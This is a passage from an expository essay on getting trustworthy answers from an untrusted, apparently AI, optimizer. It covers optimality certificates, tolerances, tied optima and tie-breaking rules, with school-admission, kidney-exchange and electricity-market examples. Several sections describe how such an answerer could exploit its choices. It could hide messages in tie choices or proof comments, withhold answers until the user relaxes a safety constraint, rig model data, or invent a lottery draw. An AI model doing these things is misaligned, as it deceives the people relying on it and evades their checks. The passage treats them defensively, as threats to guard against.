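The answerer can also have a choice of certificate, even when only one plan is optimal. Suppose that supplier W, which has had no sales limit so far, can supply at most 100 units. Buying everything from W for 5,000 euros is still the only optimal plan, but there are now many proofs that it is optimal. The answerer can value each unit at any price from 50 to 51 euros, provided it subtracts the amount above 50 for each unit of W's capacity. At 51, for example, the bound is 100 × 51 − 100 × 1 = 5,000.

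If the buyer uses the certificate only to check the plan, it doesn't matter which price the answerer picked. But electricity markets pay power stations according to multipliers like this one. If the buyer did the same, W would receive between 5,000 and 5,100 euros, depending on the answerer's price. A recipient who uses the multipliers for anything beyond the check should therefore decide in advance which ones she wants.

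Longer certificates leave the answerer more choice. The answerer can split a tree into cases in a different order or add valid steps that a proof doesn't need. VeriPB files also allow comments, which the checker skips. The simplest protection is to have the checker read the file, report whether the proof is valid, and delete the file without showing it to anyone.

### The cost of the last fraction of a percent

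For some problems, getting close to the optimum is easy, but reaching it may be very hard. In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, given each item's weight and value. One exact method goes through the items one by one and records the smallest weight needed for each total value it can reach. This works well if the values are small whole numbers, but with 100 items and values of about 20 digits, it would take around 10²⁴ steps.

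Rounding the values makes the table much smaller. For a tolerance of 1%, it is enough to round each value down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the largest value. A selection has at most 100 items, and each loses less than one ten-thousandth of the largest value, so the total loss is less than 1% of the largest value. If every item fits on its own, the optimum is at least the largest value, so the loss is also less than 1% of the optimum. Filling the table now takes about 100 million steps, or about a second on a computer. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance multiplies the work by ten.

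No known exact method is fast on every knapsack problem, and none exists if P is not equal to NP, as most researchers believe. Good solvers still handle most knapsack problems that come up in practice.

In other problems, a solver may find the best answer early and spend most of its time proving that it is the best. In 2004, a team that included the mathematician William Cook proved that a tour of 855,597 units was the shortest through 24,978 places in Sweden. They already had the tour when they began the last step, raising the proven lower bound from 855,595 to 855,597. Closing that gap of about 0.0002% took roughly eight years of computing time, spread over many machines.

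A nonzero gap can still prove an exact optimum. If every possible cost is a whole number of cents, a lower bound less than one cent below the answer's cost proves that the answer is optimal, because no possible cost lies in between. For a project of 100,000 euros, the gap must be below one part in ten million, which is a thousand times tighter than the solvers' usual default but still easier to reach than zero.

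An untrusted answerer can also use the difficulty of closing the gap as an excuse, saying that it found a plan within 0.1% but could not prove an optimum. The recipient may then loosen the check to get a plan at all. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes the same danger for its own safety constraint, where an AI could withhold answers until the user relaxes the constraint enough to let a dangerous one through. The post suggests comparing several AI systems, though this fails if they all follow the same strategy. A recipient can also fix the tolerance before asking and not change it afterwards.

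### Errors in the data

An exact answer is only as accurate as the data in the problem. If the buyer's data put S's price 2% too low, at 49.98 euros instead of 51, the exact optimum moves the entire order from W to S. A 1% tolerance would let an answerer give S at most half the order, so someone who controls the data can shift more of it with a small error. On this view, requiring an exact optimum moves the discretion from the answerer to whoever estimates the prices.

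In practice, the proven optimum of a model may not be the optimum of the real problem. Sioshansi and Tignor warn that owners of flexible power stations may misstate their costs and technical limits to make their income steadier, so the grid operator optimizes with false information. They also point out that operators simplify the physics of power lines, so the exact optimum of the operator's model is probably not the true optimum. *PBLean* (2026), which checks VeriPB proofs inside a proof assistant, warns more generally that a certificate doesn't show whether the constraints describe the intended problem.

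The financial loss from such errors is limited. If no cost is negative and each cost in the data is within 2% of its true value, the exact optimum for the wrong data costs at most about 4% more than the true optimum. In the example, the buyer pays 5,100 euros instead of 5,000. This limit does not restrict who gets the order, which is what a data supplier trying to influence the result would care about.

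Allowing a tolerance doesn't help with this problem, because the check still uses the same data and the answerer now has some choice in addition to the data supplier's. When S's price is wrongly given as 49.98, a check with a 1% tolerance accepts every possible split of the order.

The buyer can also control data more easily than an answerer's choice. She can fix the prices before anyone solves the problem, publish them and ask the suppliers to confirm them. An answerer chooses within a tolerance later and doesn't have to give a reason. The buyer can also find out which numbers matter. W remains the best supplier as long as S charges more than 50 euros. S's price is 51 euros in her data, so the answer changes if the true price is 2% lower, which makes that price worth checking.

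A proof of optimality protects the buyer only if the answerer and the data supplier are different parties. An AI system that also builds the model from a description in words can pick prices and constraints that make its preferred plan optimal.

### The case for good-enough answers

A different objection is that the recipient may not want the optimum, because objectives always leave things out. An engineer who asks for the cheapest bridge that meets a list of load requirements gets one with no strength to spare, because spare strength costs money. If the list omits a load, such as a rare kind of wind, the exact optimum may collapse where an ordinary bridge costing 5% more would have stood.

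This is one reason to accept any answer that scores above some threshold, as the user does in *How to safely use an optimizer*. The post warns that she must set the threshold where the objective still reflects what she wants, since very high scores may come from exploiting its flaws. It also explains how she can get a nearly random choice among the passing answers, by picking a random function that sorts all possible answers into, say, a million groups and accepting only answers from one group. If about a million answers score well enough, about one is likely to remain. The AI has to find it, and the user can easily check that it belongs to the right group.

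The post compares this to quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the top few percent of possible actions instead of taking the best one. The method needs a rough estimate of how many answers pass, and according to the post, it isn't clear how to get one. Too few groups would leave the AI a choice of answers, while too many may leave no answer at all.

The objection is right about flawed objectives, but the benefit comes from the random draw, not from the tolerance. An answerer that picks freely among good-enough bridges can still pick the exact optimum, which is the one that falls down. Whatever the objective leaves out, the worst-case harm H(ε) never decreases as the tolerance grows, so asking for less than the optimum never protects a recipient against an answerer that wants to harm her.

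A recipient who knows roughly what her objective misses can put it into the constraints. The engineer can require the bridge to carry 50% more than the expected load and then ask for the exact optimum. This gives her a margin without letting the answerer decide where it goes. The margin may not cover a load she never thought of, but the outcome depends on her specification, which she can test on small cases with a solver she trusts.

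Requiring a proven exact optimum works best for problems such as delivery plans or crew rotas, where the recipient can write down nearly everything that matters. For an open-ended request, such as a business plan with the highest possible profit, the exact optimum may well include things that nobody thought to forbid. In that case, a random draw from decent plans would be safer if most decent plans are harmless.

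## Testing whether the optimum is tied

A proven optimum may still be tied with other answers, as in the school example and in most of the test problems Serra and Hooker examined. A recipient who insists on an exact optimum therefore needs to find out whether it is tied and, if so, whether the tie matters to anyone.

### Where ties come from

Many ties come from interchangeable units. Suppose a workshop has four identical machines, and an optimal schedule gives each a different list of jobs. Swapping the lists between machines doesn't change the cost, so there are at least 24 optimal schedules. With k machines, relabelling gives up to k! schedules (k factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k). The number is smaller if two machines are idle, because swapping them changes nothing. Identical stations also produce the five tied power schedules in Eldridge and colleagues' small example.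 The lift that can carry 50 of 101 identical parcels has about 2 × 10²⁹ best loads for the same reason.

Options that differ in reality can also tie if they have the same numbers in the data, and rounding makes this more common. If supplier W charges 50 euros a unit and supplier S charges 50.004, buying all 100 units from W is the only optimal plan. If the buyer's software stores prices in whole cents, both prices become 50.00, and every split of the order has a calculated cost of 5,000 euros.

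An objective that counts people, such as the number a programme serves, produces ties because each person adds the same amount. For example, replacing pupil A with pupil B leaves the number of filled places unchanged.

Some of these ties change only labels, while others affect who gains. To tell them apart, the recipient can list what each affected person would get under each optimum. If the lists are the same, the tie is harmless to those people. But she has to know whom to include. Two trucks may be identical, for example, but their drivers will care which of them gets the route that ends at midnight. Even a pure labelling choice can carry a hidden message, as the choice among the 100 small farms could.

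### Linear programs: one optimum or infinitely many

The feasible plans of a linear program with three variables usually form a solid with flat sides. If the solid is turned so that height represents cost and set on a table, it touches the table at a corner, along an edge or with a whole side. The part that touches is called the optimal face. Lahiri (2024), in *The Non-Substitution Theorem, Uniqueness of Solution and Convex combinations*, gives a simple proof that, when the feasible plans are bounded, the optimal plans are exactly the blends of the optimal corners. A linear program that has an optimum therefore has either one optimal plan or infinitely many. If W and S both charge 50 euros, the optimal face is the line of plans between buying everything from W and buying everything from S. With a third supplier at the same price, the face would be a triangle.

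Mangasarian published an exact test for uniqueness in 1979 and restated it thirty years later in Mangasarian and Recht's *Probability of Unique Integer Solution to a System of Linear Equations* (2009). Take the problem of minimizing hᵀx subject to Gx = g and Px ≥ q, and let x̄ be an optimal plan. Let P₌ stand for the rows of P whose limits x̄ meets exactly. Then x̄ is the only optimum if and only if no z other than zero satisfies

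Gz = 0, P₌z ≥ 0 and hᵀz ≤ 0.

Here z is a change to the plan. The conditions mean that the change keeps all the equations true, breaks no limit that the plan has already reached, and doesn't raise the cost. The other limits don't matter, since a small enough step in any direction stays within them.

Suppose both suppliers charge 50 euros and the buyer orders all 100 units from W. Moving one unit to S is allowed, since the total stays at 100 and S's share rises from zero. The cost stays the same, so the optimum is tied. If S charges 51 euros instead, moving a unit to S raises the cost by a euro, and moving one from S to W would require a negative purchase from S, so the optimum is unique.

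A computer can search for z with linear programs. Any suitable z can be scaled down, so the computer can limit its entries to between −1 and 1 and find the smallest and largest possible value of each. If all of these are zero, the optimum is unique. That takes two solves per variable, but Appa's *On the uniqueness of solutions to linear programs* (2002) showed that one solve is enough if the known optimum is a corner. For a problem with equations and variables that can't be negative, this single-solve test is the range method with no tolerance. The recipient fixes the cost at its optimal value and finds the largest possible sum of the variables that are zero in the known optimum. If that sum is zero, the optimum is unique. Otherwise the new solution is another optimum.

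The test works because no other feasible plan uses only the variables that are nonzero at the corner, so any other optimum must use at least one variable that is zero there. With the two suppliers, the only such variable is the amount bought from S. Its maximum among optimal plans is 100 when both suppliers charge 50 euros and zero when S charges 51.

The recipient doesn't have to run these tests, because an untrusted answerer can prove uniqueness with an ordinary certificate. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) states that an optimum is unique if and only if it is a corner and some dual solution gives nonzero multipliers to all the constraints that the optimum meets exactly, and to no others. In the two-supplier order, the certificate values each unit at 50 euros. S charges 51 euros, so the bill is at least 5,000 euros plus one euro for each unit bought from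 S. If S also charges 50 euros, that extra euro disappears and the proof fails.

Lahiri proves another version of Mangasarian's theorem, in which an optimum is unique exactly when it stays optimal under every sufficiently small change to the objective's coefficients. If the suppliers are tied at 50 euros and W raises its price by a thousandth of a cent, the only optimal plan is to buy everything from S. Whoever supplies the data can therefore decide a tie with an error too small to notice.

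### Two meanings of "degenerate"

Solver manuals and textbooks often discuss ties under the heading of degeneracy, but the word has two technical meanings. A corner is degenerate if more constraints meet there than are needed to fix its position. In the earlier example where W can supply at most 100 units, the plan that buys everything from W is such a corner. The required order size, W's limit and the ban on negative purchases from S all hold exactly there, and any two of them would determine the plan. That optimum is unique, although any unit price from 50 to 51 euros can be used to prove it optimal.

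In the other sense, called dual degeneracy, something the plan doesn't use could be added at no extra cost. This is the usual sign of a tie but doesn't prove one, because S may match W's price yet have nothing in stock.

A certificate can also make a unique optimum look tied. If an answerer proves the optimum with a price of 51 euros, S has no margin, so the proof doesn't show that the optimum is unique. A price of 50.50 euros leaves S a margin of 50 cents and does prove uniqueness. A recipient who wants proof of uniqueness should ask for it, because a valid proof of optimality may not contain it.

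### Excluding the known optimum

For integer programs, the direct test is to forbid the known optimum, solve the problem again and compare the two values. Let t, a, b and c be 1 if the twins, A, B and C get places and 0 if they don't, and suppose that the solver has returned A, B and C. The school adds the constraint

t + (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c) ≥ 1.

The left side counts the decisions that differ from the known answer, so this constraint excludes only that answer. The next solve might return the twins and A, who also fill three places, which proves a tie. If the school keeps excluding each answer it finds, the fifth solve returns an answer that fills only two places, so there are exactly four optima.

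The second solve must be as exact as the first. A solver that stops within 0.01% of the optimum may return a slightly worse plan even though a tied one exists, and the recipient would wrongly conclude that her optimum is unique. She can more safely ask for a proof that every other answer is worse. This proof establishes both optimality and uniqueness, and the certificate formats for integer programs can express it. It usually takes more work than a proof of optimality alone, because the solver can no longer discard a case whose bound equals the best value found. If the problem has continuous variables, such as the output of each power station, the recipient must also fix the whole-number decisions and test the remaining linear program for ties.

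Solving an integer program with fractional values allowed can sometimes rule out a tie. If this relaxed problem has a unique optimum, and that optimum is whole, the integer program has no other optimum. Mangasarian and Recht studied how often a similar argument succeeds in a related problem without an objective, where n unknowns must each be 1 or −1 and satisfy m random equations. They proved that the chance of success equals the chance of getting at most m − 1 heads in n − 1 coin tosses, so it is high when there are clearly more than half as many equations as unknowns. In their experiments, the argument succeeded in all 60 runs above that threshold and in 14 of the 30 runs exactly at it. Random equations rarely contain the equal coefficients that cause ties in practice, so the argument will probably succeed less often for schedules and selections.

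Excluding one answer at a time is slow when most tied answers differ only in their labels. A haulier with ten identical trucks might have to exclude millions of relabelled plans before finding one that changes anything for a customer. In *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023) instead find one optimum and then, for each person, force the opposite decision and solve again. If the objective value stays the same, the decision for that person depends on which optimum is chosen. If it gets worse, or no feasible answer remains, every optimum makes the same decision for that person. With n people this takes at most n + 1 solves, however many optima there are.

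The school may need to solve the problem only three times. Suppose the first solution is the twins and A. Forcing the twins out gives A, B and C, so the places of the twins, B and C all depend on how the tie is broken. Forcing A out gives, say, the twins and B, so A's place depends on it too.

Collecting a few optima and looking for people who appear in all of them isn't enough to show who is always selected. Demeulemeester and colleagues give an example in which any two of three people can be selected. Two of these optima together include everyone, but one person appears in both and wrongly seems certain of a place.

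Constraints that speed up the solver can hide ties. A modeller might notice that A, B and C are interchangeable and add a rule that B gets a place only if A does, and C only if B does. The rule leaves the best value unchanged, but the only remaining full intakes are "twins and A" and "A, B and C", so the test would show A in every optimum. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn against these rules for this reason, and a recipient should run the test on a model without such rules.

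### How hard it is to decide uniqueness

Testing for a tie in an integer program is extremely hard in the worst case. The standard result concerns the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *On the complexity of unique solutions* (1982; journal version 1984), Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether the shortest tour is unique is complete for a class of problems called Δ₂P (delta-two-P).

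Δ₂P is defined using the better-known class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, NP contains the question of whether there is a tour of at most 500 kilometres, where the tour itself is the evidence. Δ₂P contains the questions that a fast procedure could answer if it could ask NP questions and get instant, correct replies, where each question can depend on earlier replies.

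Testing whether the shortest tour is unique fits this description. If its length is a whole number below a million, twenty questions about whether there is a tour of at most a given length will find it, because each reply halves the range. One more question, whether two different tours have that length, settles whether the shortest tour is unique. The problem is complete for Δ₂P, so every other problem in the class can be translated into a question about unique tours. A fast general test for uniqueness would therefore solve all of them, including every problem in NP.

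Such hardness also limits what an answerer can prove. *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems* (2013) classifies two further families of decision problems as complete for Δ₂P, so they are unlikely to belong to NP. If they don't, some unique optima have no short proof of uniqueness. An answerer can prove that a proposed optimum is tied, however, by presenting a second answer with the same value. These are worst-case results, and the extra solve may well be practical for a problem that a solver can finish in minutes.

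### What solvers do with ties

Solvers normally return one of the tied optima without indicating that others exist. The school example comes from Demeulemeester and colleagues, who ran it on two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9, at their default settings. Both always selected A, B and C, whatever the order of the variables, so the twins never got a place, although three of the four full intakes include them.

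Shuffling the list of applicants would therefore not have helped the twins. It can even out the chances of the three single pupils, whom the solver can distinguish only by position. But the twins' variable counts for two children, so the solver can distinguish it from the others wherever it appears in the list. Demeulemeester and colleagues found no clear reason for the solver's choice. They tested only these two versions, and newer ones may give different results, though not necessarily fairer ones.

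Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (2021), report that in kidney exchange the selected plan depends heavily on the order of the input and on how the optimization is implemented. But when they changed the solver's random seed, they got the same plans every time. Getting the same answer from repeated runs of a solver is therefore no evidence that the optimum is unique.

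### Tied plans in kidney exchange

In kidney exchange, ties determine who receives a transplant. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Larger exchanges involve three pairs in a cycle, or a chain that begins with an altruistic donor, who has no paired patient. Programmes collect the pairs in a pool and usually solve an integer program to maximize the number of transplants, so every patient counts equally.

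Farnadi and colleagues listed all the optimal plans for simulated pools based on Canadian and US data, with 50 pools of each size from each country. They allowed cycles and chains of up to three. The table gives the average number of plans with the maximum number of transplants and the average number of different groups of patients those plans would treat.

| Size of pool | Canada: plans | Canada: patient groups | US: plans | US: patient groups |
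|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 12 | 256 | 31 |
| 30 | 2,820 | 30 | 8,524 | 86 |
| 40 | 180,155 | 92 | 220,181 | 2,522 |
| 50 | 363,764 | 658 | 352,953 | 6,570 |
| 60 | 354,277 | 1,718 | 594,217 | 7,001 |
| 70 | 616,120 | 2,750 | 788,673 | 10,953 |

Most of the tied plans treat the same patients and differ only in who donates to whom. Even so, the tied plans for a Canadian pool of 70 offer an average of 2,750 different groups of patients to treat. The averages for larger pools are probably too low, because the fastest method did not finish within 30 minutes for about half of them, presumably those with the most ties. Excluding one plan at a time worked only for pools of up to 40.

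Many programmes apply further criteria after the number of transplants, such as the number of separate cycles. When Farnadi and colleagues applied several in order of priority, the average number of tied plans for Canadian pools of 70 fell from 616,120 to 9,318. The programme's own rules therefore still leave thousands of plans tied.

Carvalho and Lodi (2019), in *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs*, allowed only swaps between two patient-donor pairs. A computer can find a largest set of such swaps quickly, but counting all the largest sets is hard. In pools they simulated from Canadian data, one with 40 pairs had 177,270 largest sets and one with 50 pairs had 303,240. The count did not finish within two hours for seven of the ten pools with 50 pairs.

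The number of ties depended strongly on the patients, because there are few ways to tie when few swaps are possible. The pools above reflected the Canadian programme in 2009, when about 14% of patients were compatible with almost no donors. By 2013 the proportion was 53%. Ten pools of 50 pairs simulated with that figure had between 1 and 6,736 largest sets.

Ties can affect whole provinces as well as individual patients. Carvalho and Lodi imagined that each province first arranges swaps among its own patients and that a national body then matches the remaining pairs across provinces. They checked whether any province could get more of its own patients treated by changing its internal swaps. In one pool of 30 pairs, 216 plans tied with the same number of transplants. Under about 97% of them, at least one province could gain this way, so an answerer that picked one of those plans would give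 a province an incentive to depart from it.

They also considered a finer objective that weights each transplant by the donor's age, since kidneys from younger donors tend to last longer. They expected these weights to make exact ties less common. A small difference in donors' ages can then decide which patient gets a kidney.

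## Prescribing a tie-breaking rule

When a problem has several optimal answers, the recipient can publish a tie-breaking rule with the problem and accept only an optimal answer that the rule selects. The answerer then has no choice left, unless the rule leaves several answers tied and the answerer can choose among those.

### A fixed order

The simplest rule that never leaves a tie puts the variables in an order and makes each in turn as large as possible, without giving up anything gained earlier. Mathematicians call this the lexicographic rule, because dictionaries sort words in the same way, by the first letter, then the second, and so on. Suppose the school fixes the order twins, A, B, C:

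1. Fill as many places as possible, which leaves the four full intakes.
2. Among these, admit the twins if possible. That leaves the twins with A, B or C.
3. Among these, admit A if possible. Only "twins and A" remains.
4. B and C can no longer get a place.

Each step settles the value of one variable, so two different answers can't both remain at the end. This also works for linear programs. If suppliers W and S both charge 50 euros and W comes first in the order, W gets all 100 units.

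An order that skips some variables can leave ties among them. In kidney exchange, for example, a ranking of the patients determines who gets a transplant but may not determine which donor gives to whom.

### The same rule in one solve

The school can get the same result from a single solve by adjusting the weights in its objective. It first multiplies the weights by 16, giving 32 for the twins and 16 for each single pupil. This doesn't change which selections are best. It then adds a bonus based on the order: 8 for the twins, 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The new weights are 40, 20, 18 and 17.

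| Selection | Places filled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Twins and A | 3 | 60 |
| Twins and B | 3 | 58 |
| Twins and C | 3 | 57 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 55 |
| Twins | 2 | 40 |
| A and B | 2 | 38 |
| The other six | 2 or fewer | 37 or less |

The tie is gone, and no selection with an empty place scores above 40. Demeulemeester and colleagues give the general recipe, which adds ½ to the weight of whoever comes first, ¼ to the next, ⅛ to the next and so on. The bonuses of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are these fractions multiplied by 16. They show that any set of bonuses works if it meets two conditions. First, all the bonuses together must be less than the smallest possible gap between an optimal and a non-optimal answer, or a selection with an empty place might win on bonuses. Here an empty place lowers the score by 16 and the bonuses add up to 15. Second, each bonus must be larger than all the later ones combined,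 as 8 is larger than 4 + 2 + 1.

Weights that violate the second condition can create a new tie. If the twins' bonus were 3 instead of 8, their weight would be 35, and "twins and A" would score 55, the same as "A, B and C".

The recipe requires an objective that takes only whole-number values, since otherwise the gap between the best answer and the next best could be smaller than any bonus fixed in advance. It also needs high numerical precision when there are many variables, because each bonus is half the previous one.

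### Who sets the order

If the school puts the twins last instead, A, B and C get bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, and the twins get 1. The weights are then 33 for the twins and 24, 20 and 18 for the others. The three single pupils together score 62, and the best selection that includes the twins scores 57, so the twins stay out. With either set of weights, the best selection always fills the school. Whoever orders the variables or sets the weights therefore makes the choice that the answerer used to make.

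The school may well prefer to prescribe a tie-breaking order, because it can fix the order once, in public, before it knows who will apply, and parents can object to it. But if it sets the order after reading the applications, the head teacher can favour a particular child as easily as the answerer could. And if an AI system writes the model as well as solving it, a rule such as "in the order of the variables" lets the AI choose the tie-breaking order.

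People can also adapt to a tie-breaking order they know. If a buyer breaks ties alphabetically, a supplier can register under a name that starts with "AAA". If ties go to the earliest applicant, people who can apply within a second of applications opening have an advantage. The safest orders are those that nobody can influence or predict, which is one reason to draw them by lot.

### Ranked aims

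Most organisations would rather break ties by something they care about than by position in a list. They can rank several objectives, find the best value of the first, and then optimize each later one only among the answers that are still tied. A school might want a full intake first and then the shortest total distance from the children's homes. Suppose the twins each live one kilometre away, A and B each live two kilometres away, and C lives five kilometres away. "Twins and A" and "twins and B" both total four kilometres, so the answerer still chooses between A and B.

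A list of linear objectives is certain to leave one answer if it contains as many objectives as there are variables and none of these is a weighted sum of the others, because their values then determine every variable. The fixed order is the simplest example, with each variable serving as an objective. A shorter list may leave one answer for particular data, but the recipient can't count on it. She can still rank a few aims that matter to her and end the list with a fixed order, which then only breaks the ties that her own aims leave.

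### The smallest sum of squares

Minimizing a single secondary objective is enough to pick out one optimal plan in a linear program if that objective is strictly convex, which means that its value at the midpoint between two different plans is always lower than the average of its values at the two plans. The usual choice is the sum of the squares of the variables. If two different optimal plans shared the smallest sum, their midpoint would also be optimal and have a smaller sum, so only one optimal plan can have it. When W and S both charge 50 euros, the rule splits an order of 100 units evenly, since 50² + 50² is 5,000, while giving everything to one supplier makes 100², or 10,000.

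The even split is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the buyer measures the goods. If she records purchases from S in boxes of two units, the rule minimizes w² + (s/2)², and the result is 20 units from W and 80 from S.

The argument fails for whole numbers, because the midpoint may not be a permitted answer. If both suppliers sell only crates of 20 units, the buyer needs five crates, and buying three from W and two from S gives the same sum of squares as buying two from W and three from S. In the school example, 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the rule only minimizes the number of applications admitted. It rules out "A, B and C", which admits three applications, and leaves the other three selections tied.

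### Drawing lots

A deterministic tie-breaking rule always gives the same result for the same data, so the same applicants lose every time. Demeulemeester and colleagues argue that when a tie-break determines what happens to people, fairness requires choosing among the optimal answers by lottery.

In the school example, the intake "A, B and C" has a 40% chance of being chosen, and each of the other three full intakes has a 20% chance. The twins are in all three of those, so their chance of a place is 3 × 20% = 60%. Each single pupil is in one of the three and in "A, B and C", so theirs is 20% + 40% = 60%. The school could hold this lottery with five balls in a bag, two of them marked "A, B and C" and one for each of the other intakes.

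Such equality isn't always possible. In another of their examples, three answers tie: one selects person 1 alone, one selects persons 2 and 3, and one selects persons 2 and 4. Person 2 gets in whenever person 1 doesn't, so their chances can be equal only at 50% each. Persons 3 and 4 then have to share the remaining 50%. A recipient therefore needs a principle for unequal cases, and Demeulemeester and colleagues compare several:

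- **Uniform.** Every optimal answer is equally likely.
- **Leximin.** The lottery makes the smallest chance anyone has as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.
- **Nash.** The lottery maximizes the product of everyone's chances. The product falls towards zero if anyone's chance does, which protects people with small chances.
- **Random serial dictatorship.** The organiser draws the people in a random order and then applies the fixed-order rule. The first person keeps only the optimal answers that include them, the next does the same with what is left, and so on. If none of the remaining answers includes a person, that person has no effect.

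The result can depend on whether the twins count as one applicant or two. The calculation for the school is short enough to do by hand.

| Lottery | Twins' chance | Each single pupil's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 50% |
| Leximin | 60% | 60% |
| Nash, pair counted once | 37.5% | 75% |
| Nash, each twin counted | 60% | 60% |
| Random serial dictatorship, one ticket for the pair | 50% | 67% |
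| Random serial dictatorship, one ticket per twin | 70% | 53% |

If the twins share one ticket, for instance, they get in exactly when it comes first or second in the order, which happens half the time. If the first two tickets belong to single pupils, "A, B and C" is the only choice that includes both. A lottery prevents anyone from picking a particular child, but whoever designs it can still greatly shift the odds.

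The uniform lottery is the easiest to explain, but it favors people who appear in many tied answers. Suppose the tied answers are person 1 alone, person 2 alone, person 3 alone, and persons 2 and 3 together. Person 1 then has only a one-in-four chance, less than the one in three that Demeulemeester and colleagues call the person's individual fair share. The other three lotteries always guarantee this share. The Nash and random-order lotteries also guarantee a proportional share to a group whose members appear in exactly the same answers, such as the twins if each counts separately. Only the Nash lottery meets two stricter standards for groups. Under the uniform and random-order lotteries, it may be possible to improve someone's odds without worsening anyone else's, which is never possible under the leximin and Nash lotteries.

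Demeulemeester and colleagues tested the lotteries on Farnadi and colleagues' simulated US kidney-exchange pools. In 30 of the 50 largest pools, the uniform lottery left some patient with less than 5% of the smallest chance that leximin would guarantee. Two makeshift methods, shuffling the order of the variables and adding a small random amount to each patient's weight, did so in almost all of them. Random serial dictatorship always gave at least 40% of the leximin guarantee, and drawing one plan this way took about as long as finding any optimal plan. (The figures for the uniform, random-order and makeshift methods are approximate, because the researchers stopped at 1,000 plans or draws.)

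Random serial dictatorship did even better at scheduling 10 to 25 jobs on one machine to minimize total lateness. Customers care how late their jobs are, not just whether they are late, so the researchers compared each customer's outcome with the best and worst that customer could get under any optimal schedule. But shuffling the variables also worked quite well on the larger scheduling problems, so its poor results in kidney exchange may not apply everywhere.

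A lottery only helps people who are in at least one optimal answer. If the school's only applicants were the twins and a set of triplets, the triplets would fill the school and the twins would have no chance under any of these rules. Demeulemeester and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has already put all her standards of fairness into the problem and considers the tied answers equally good.

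### Who draws

An answerer that reports having drawn lots could have picked the result and invented the draw. The recipient should therefore draw the lots herself, in front of the people affected, once the list of applicants is final. With random serial dictatorship, she draws only the order of the applicants, and exactly one selection of people is then correct. The answerer gains nothing from knowing the order, provided it can no longer change the data.

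The leximin and Nash lotteries take more work from the answerer, who has to calculate the probabilities. Demeulemeester and colleagues' method for leximin starts with a short list of optimal answers, finds the best lottery over that list, and asks the solver for another optimal answer that would improve it. If the list starts with "twins and A" and "A, B and C", for instance, the best lottery is a coin toss, which gives the twins, B and C a 50% chance each. The smallest chance rises to 60% only after the solver has added both "twins and B" and "twins and C". The recipient can check that every answer on the final list is optimal, add up each person's chance and draw one answer from the list.

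Even then the answerer may have a choice, which a random order would not leave. The leximin chances are unique, but different lotteries can produce them. Suppose a school can admit any two of four pupils, A, B, C and D. A coin toss between "A and B" and "C and D" gives everyone a 50% chance, and so does a toss between "A and C" and "B and D". The answerer could choose the second toss to ensure that A and B, who are best friends, never go to the same school.

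Citizens' assemblies use lotteries of this kind. Their organisers draw a panel that must meet quotas for groups such as women or people over 65. Researchers have worked out how to turn the calculated probabilities into a draw from a list of equally likely panels.

### The UK's kidney exchange

NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that organises organ donation in the UK, breaks ties with a ranked list instead of a lottery. Every three months it looks for the best combination of exchanges among the registered patients and donors. An exchange is a cycle or a chain with two or three transplants, and some of those with three contain a smaller one with two. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) ranks the criteria as follows:

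1. Carry out as many exchanges as possible that have two transplants or contain such an exchange.
2. Maximize the total number of transplants.
3. Use as few exchanges with three transplants as possible.
4. Have as many exchanges with two transplants as possible embedded in the remaining larger ones.
5. Maximize the total score of all the transplants.

The number of transplants is only the second criterion, so the rule can choose a plan with fewer of them. If a pair could either swap with another pair or join a cycle of three pairs that contains no smaller exchange, the rule picks the swap, which gives two transplants instead of three. This is probably because a small exchange is less likely to fall through, since one unsuitable kidney can stop all the transplants in a cycle.

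The score for each transplant has four parts.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Each earlier quarterly run in which the patient took part | 50 |
| How hard it is to find a compatible donor for the patient | 0 to 50 |
| How well the tissue types match | 0, 5, 10 or 15 |
| The two donors' ages differ by less than 20 years | 3 |

One earlier run is worth as many points as the maximum for being hard to match, and more than the best possible tissue match and similar donor ages combined. If two patients tie on the first four criteria in April, the one who loses on points has 50 more points in July. A patient who loses once is therefore more likely to win the next close decision, which would not happen under a fixed order or an independent lottery.

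The list ends with the score, so plans with equal scores remain tied. A patient in their first run who is compatible with practically every donor can get only eight different scores, from 0 to 18, so two such patients could easily tie for the same kidney. The points probably settle most ties between patients with different histories, but the software picks whenever they don't. The University of Glasgow supplies that software and NHSBT's statisticians write the rules, according to NHSBT's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*. Adding a sixth criterion, an order of registration numbers drawn by lot, would settle which patients to treat.

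Participants have limited room to exploit the rules. A patient might register early, with narrow limits on the age and tissue type of acceptable donors, to collect points for runs in which a match was unlikely. Hospitals might match their easy cases among themselves and register only the difficult ones, which would leave fewer possible exchanges for everyone else. NHSBT prevents this by requiring all kidney sharing to go through the national scheme. A hospital may arrange a local match only if a planned exchange has failed because of another centre, and a panel must approve it.

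### Europe's day-ahead electricity market

Power exchanges in most of Europe pool their customers' orders for the next day, and a single algorithm called EUPHEMIA matches them. It looks for the accepted orders and prices that give the largest total gain from trade. Even after it has settled the prices and decided which all-or-nothing orders to accept, different quantities and flows of power may fit them equally well. It then goes through five further steps:

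1. If the price in a zone has reached the permitted maximum, some buyers who would pay any price may go short. The algorithm first serves them from sellers in their own zone.
2. Among zones that have agreed to share shortages, it makes the unserved fraction as equal as the power lines allow.
3. It picks the largest traded quantity that fits the prices.
4. Where orders exactly at the market price carry a priority number, it fills them by priority.
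5. It chooses the routes between zones by giving each line a cost that includes the square of the flow.

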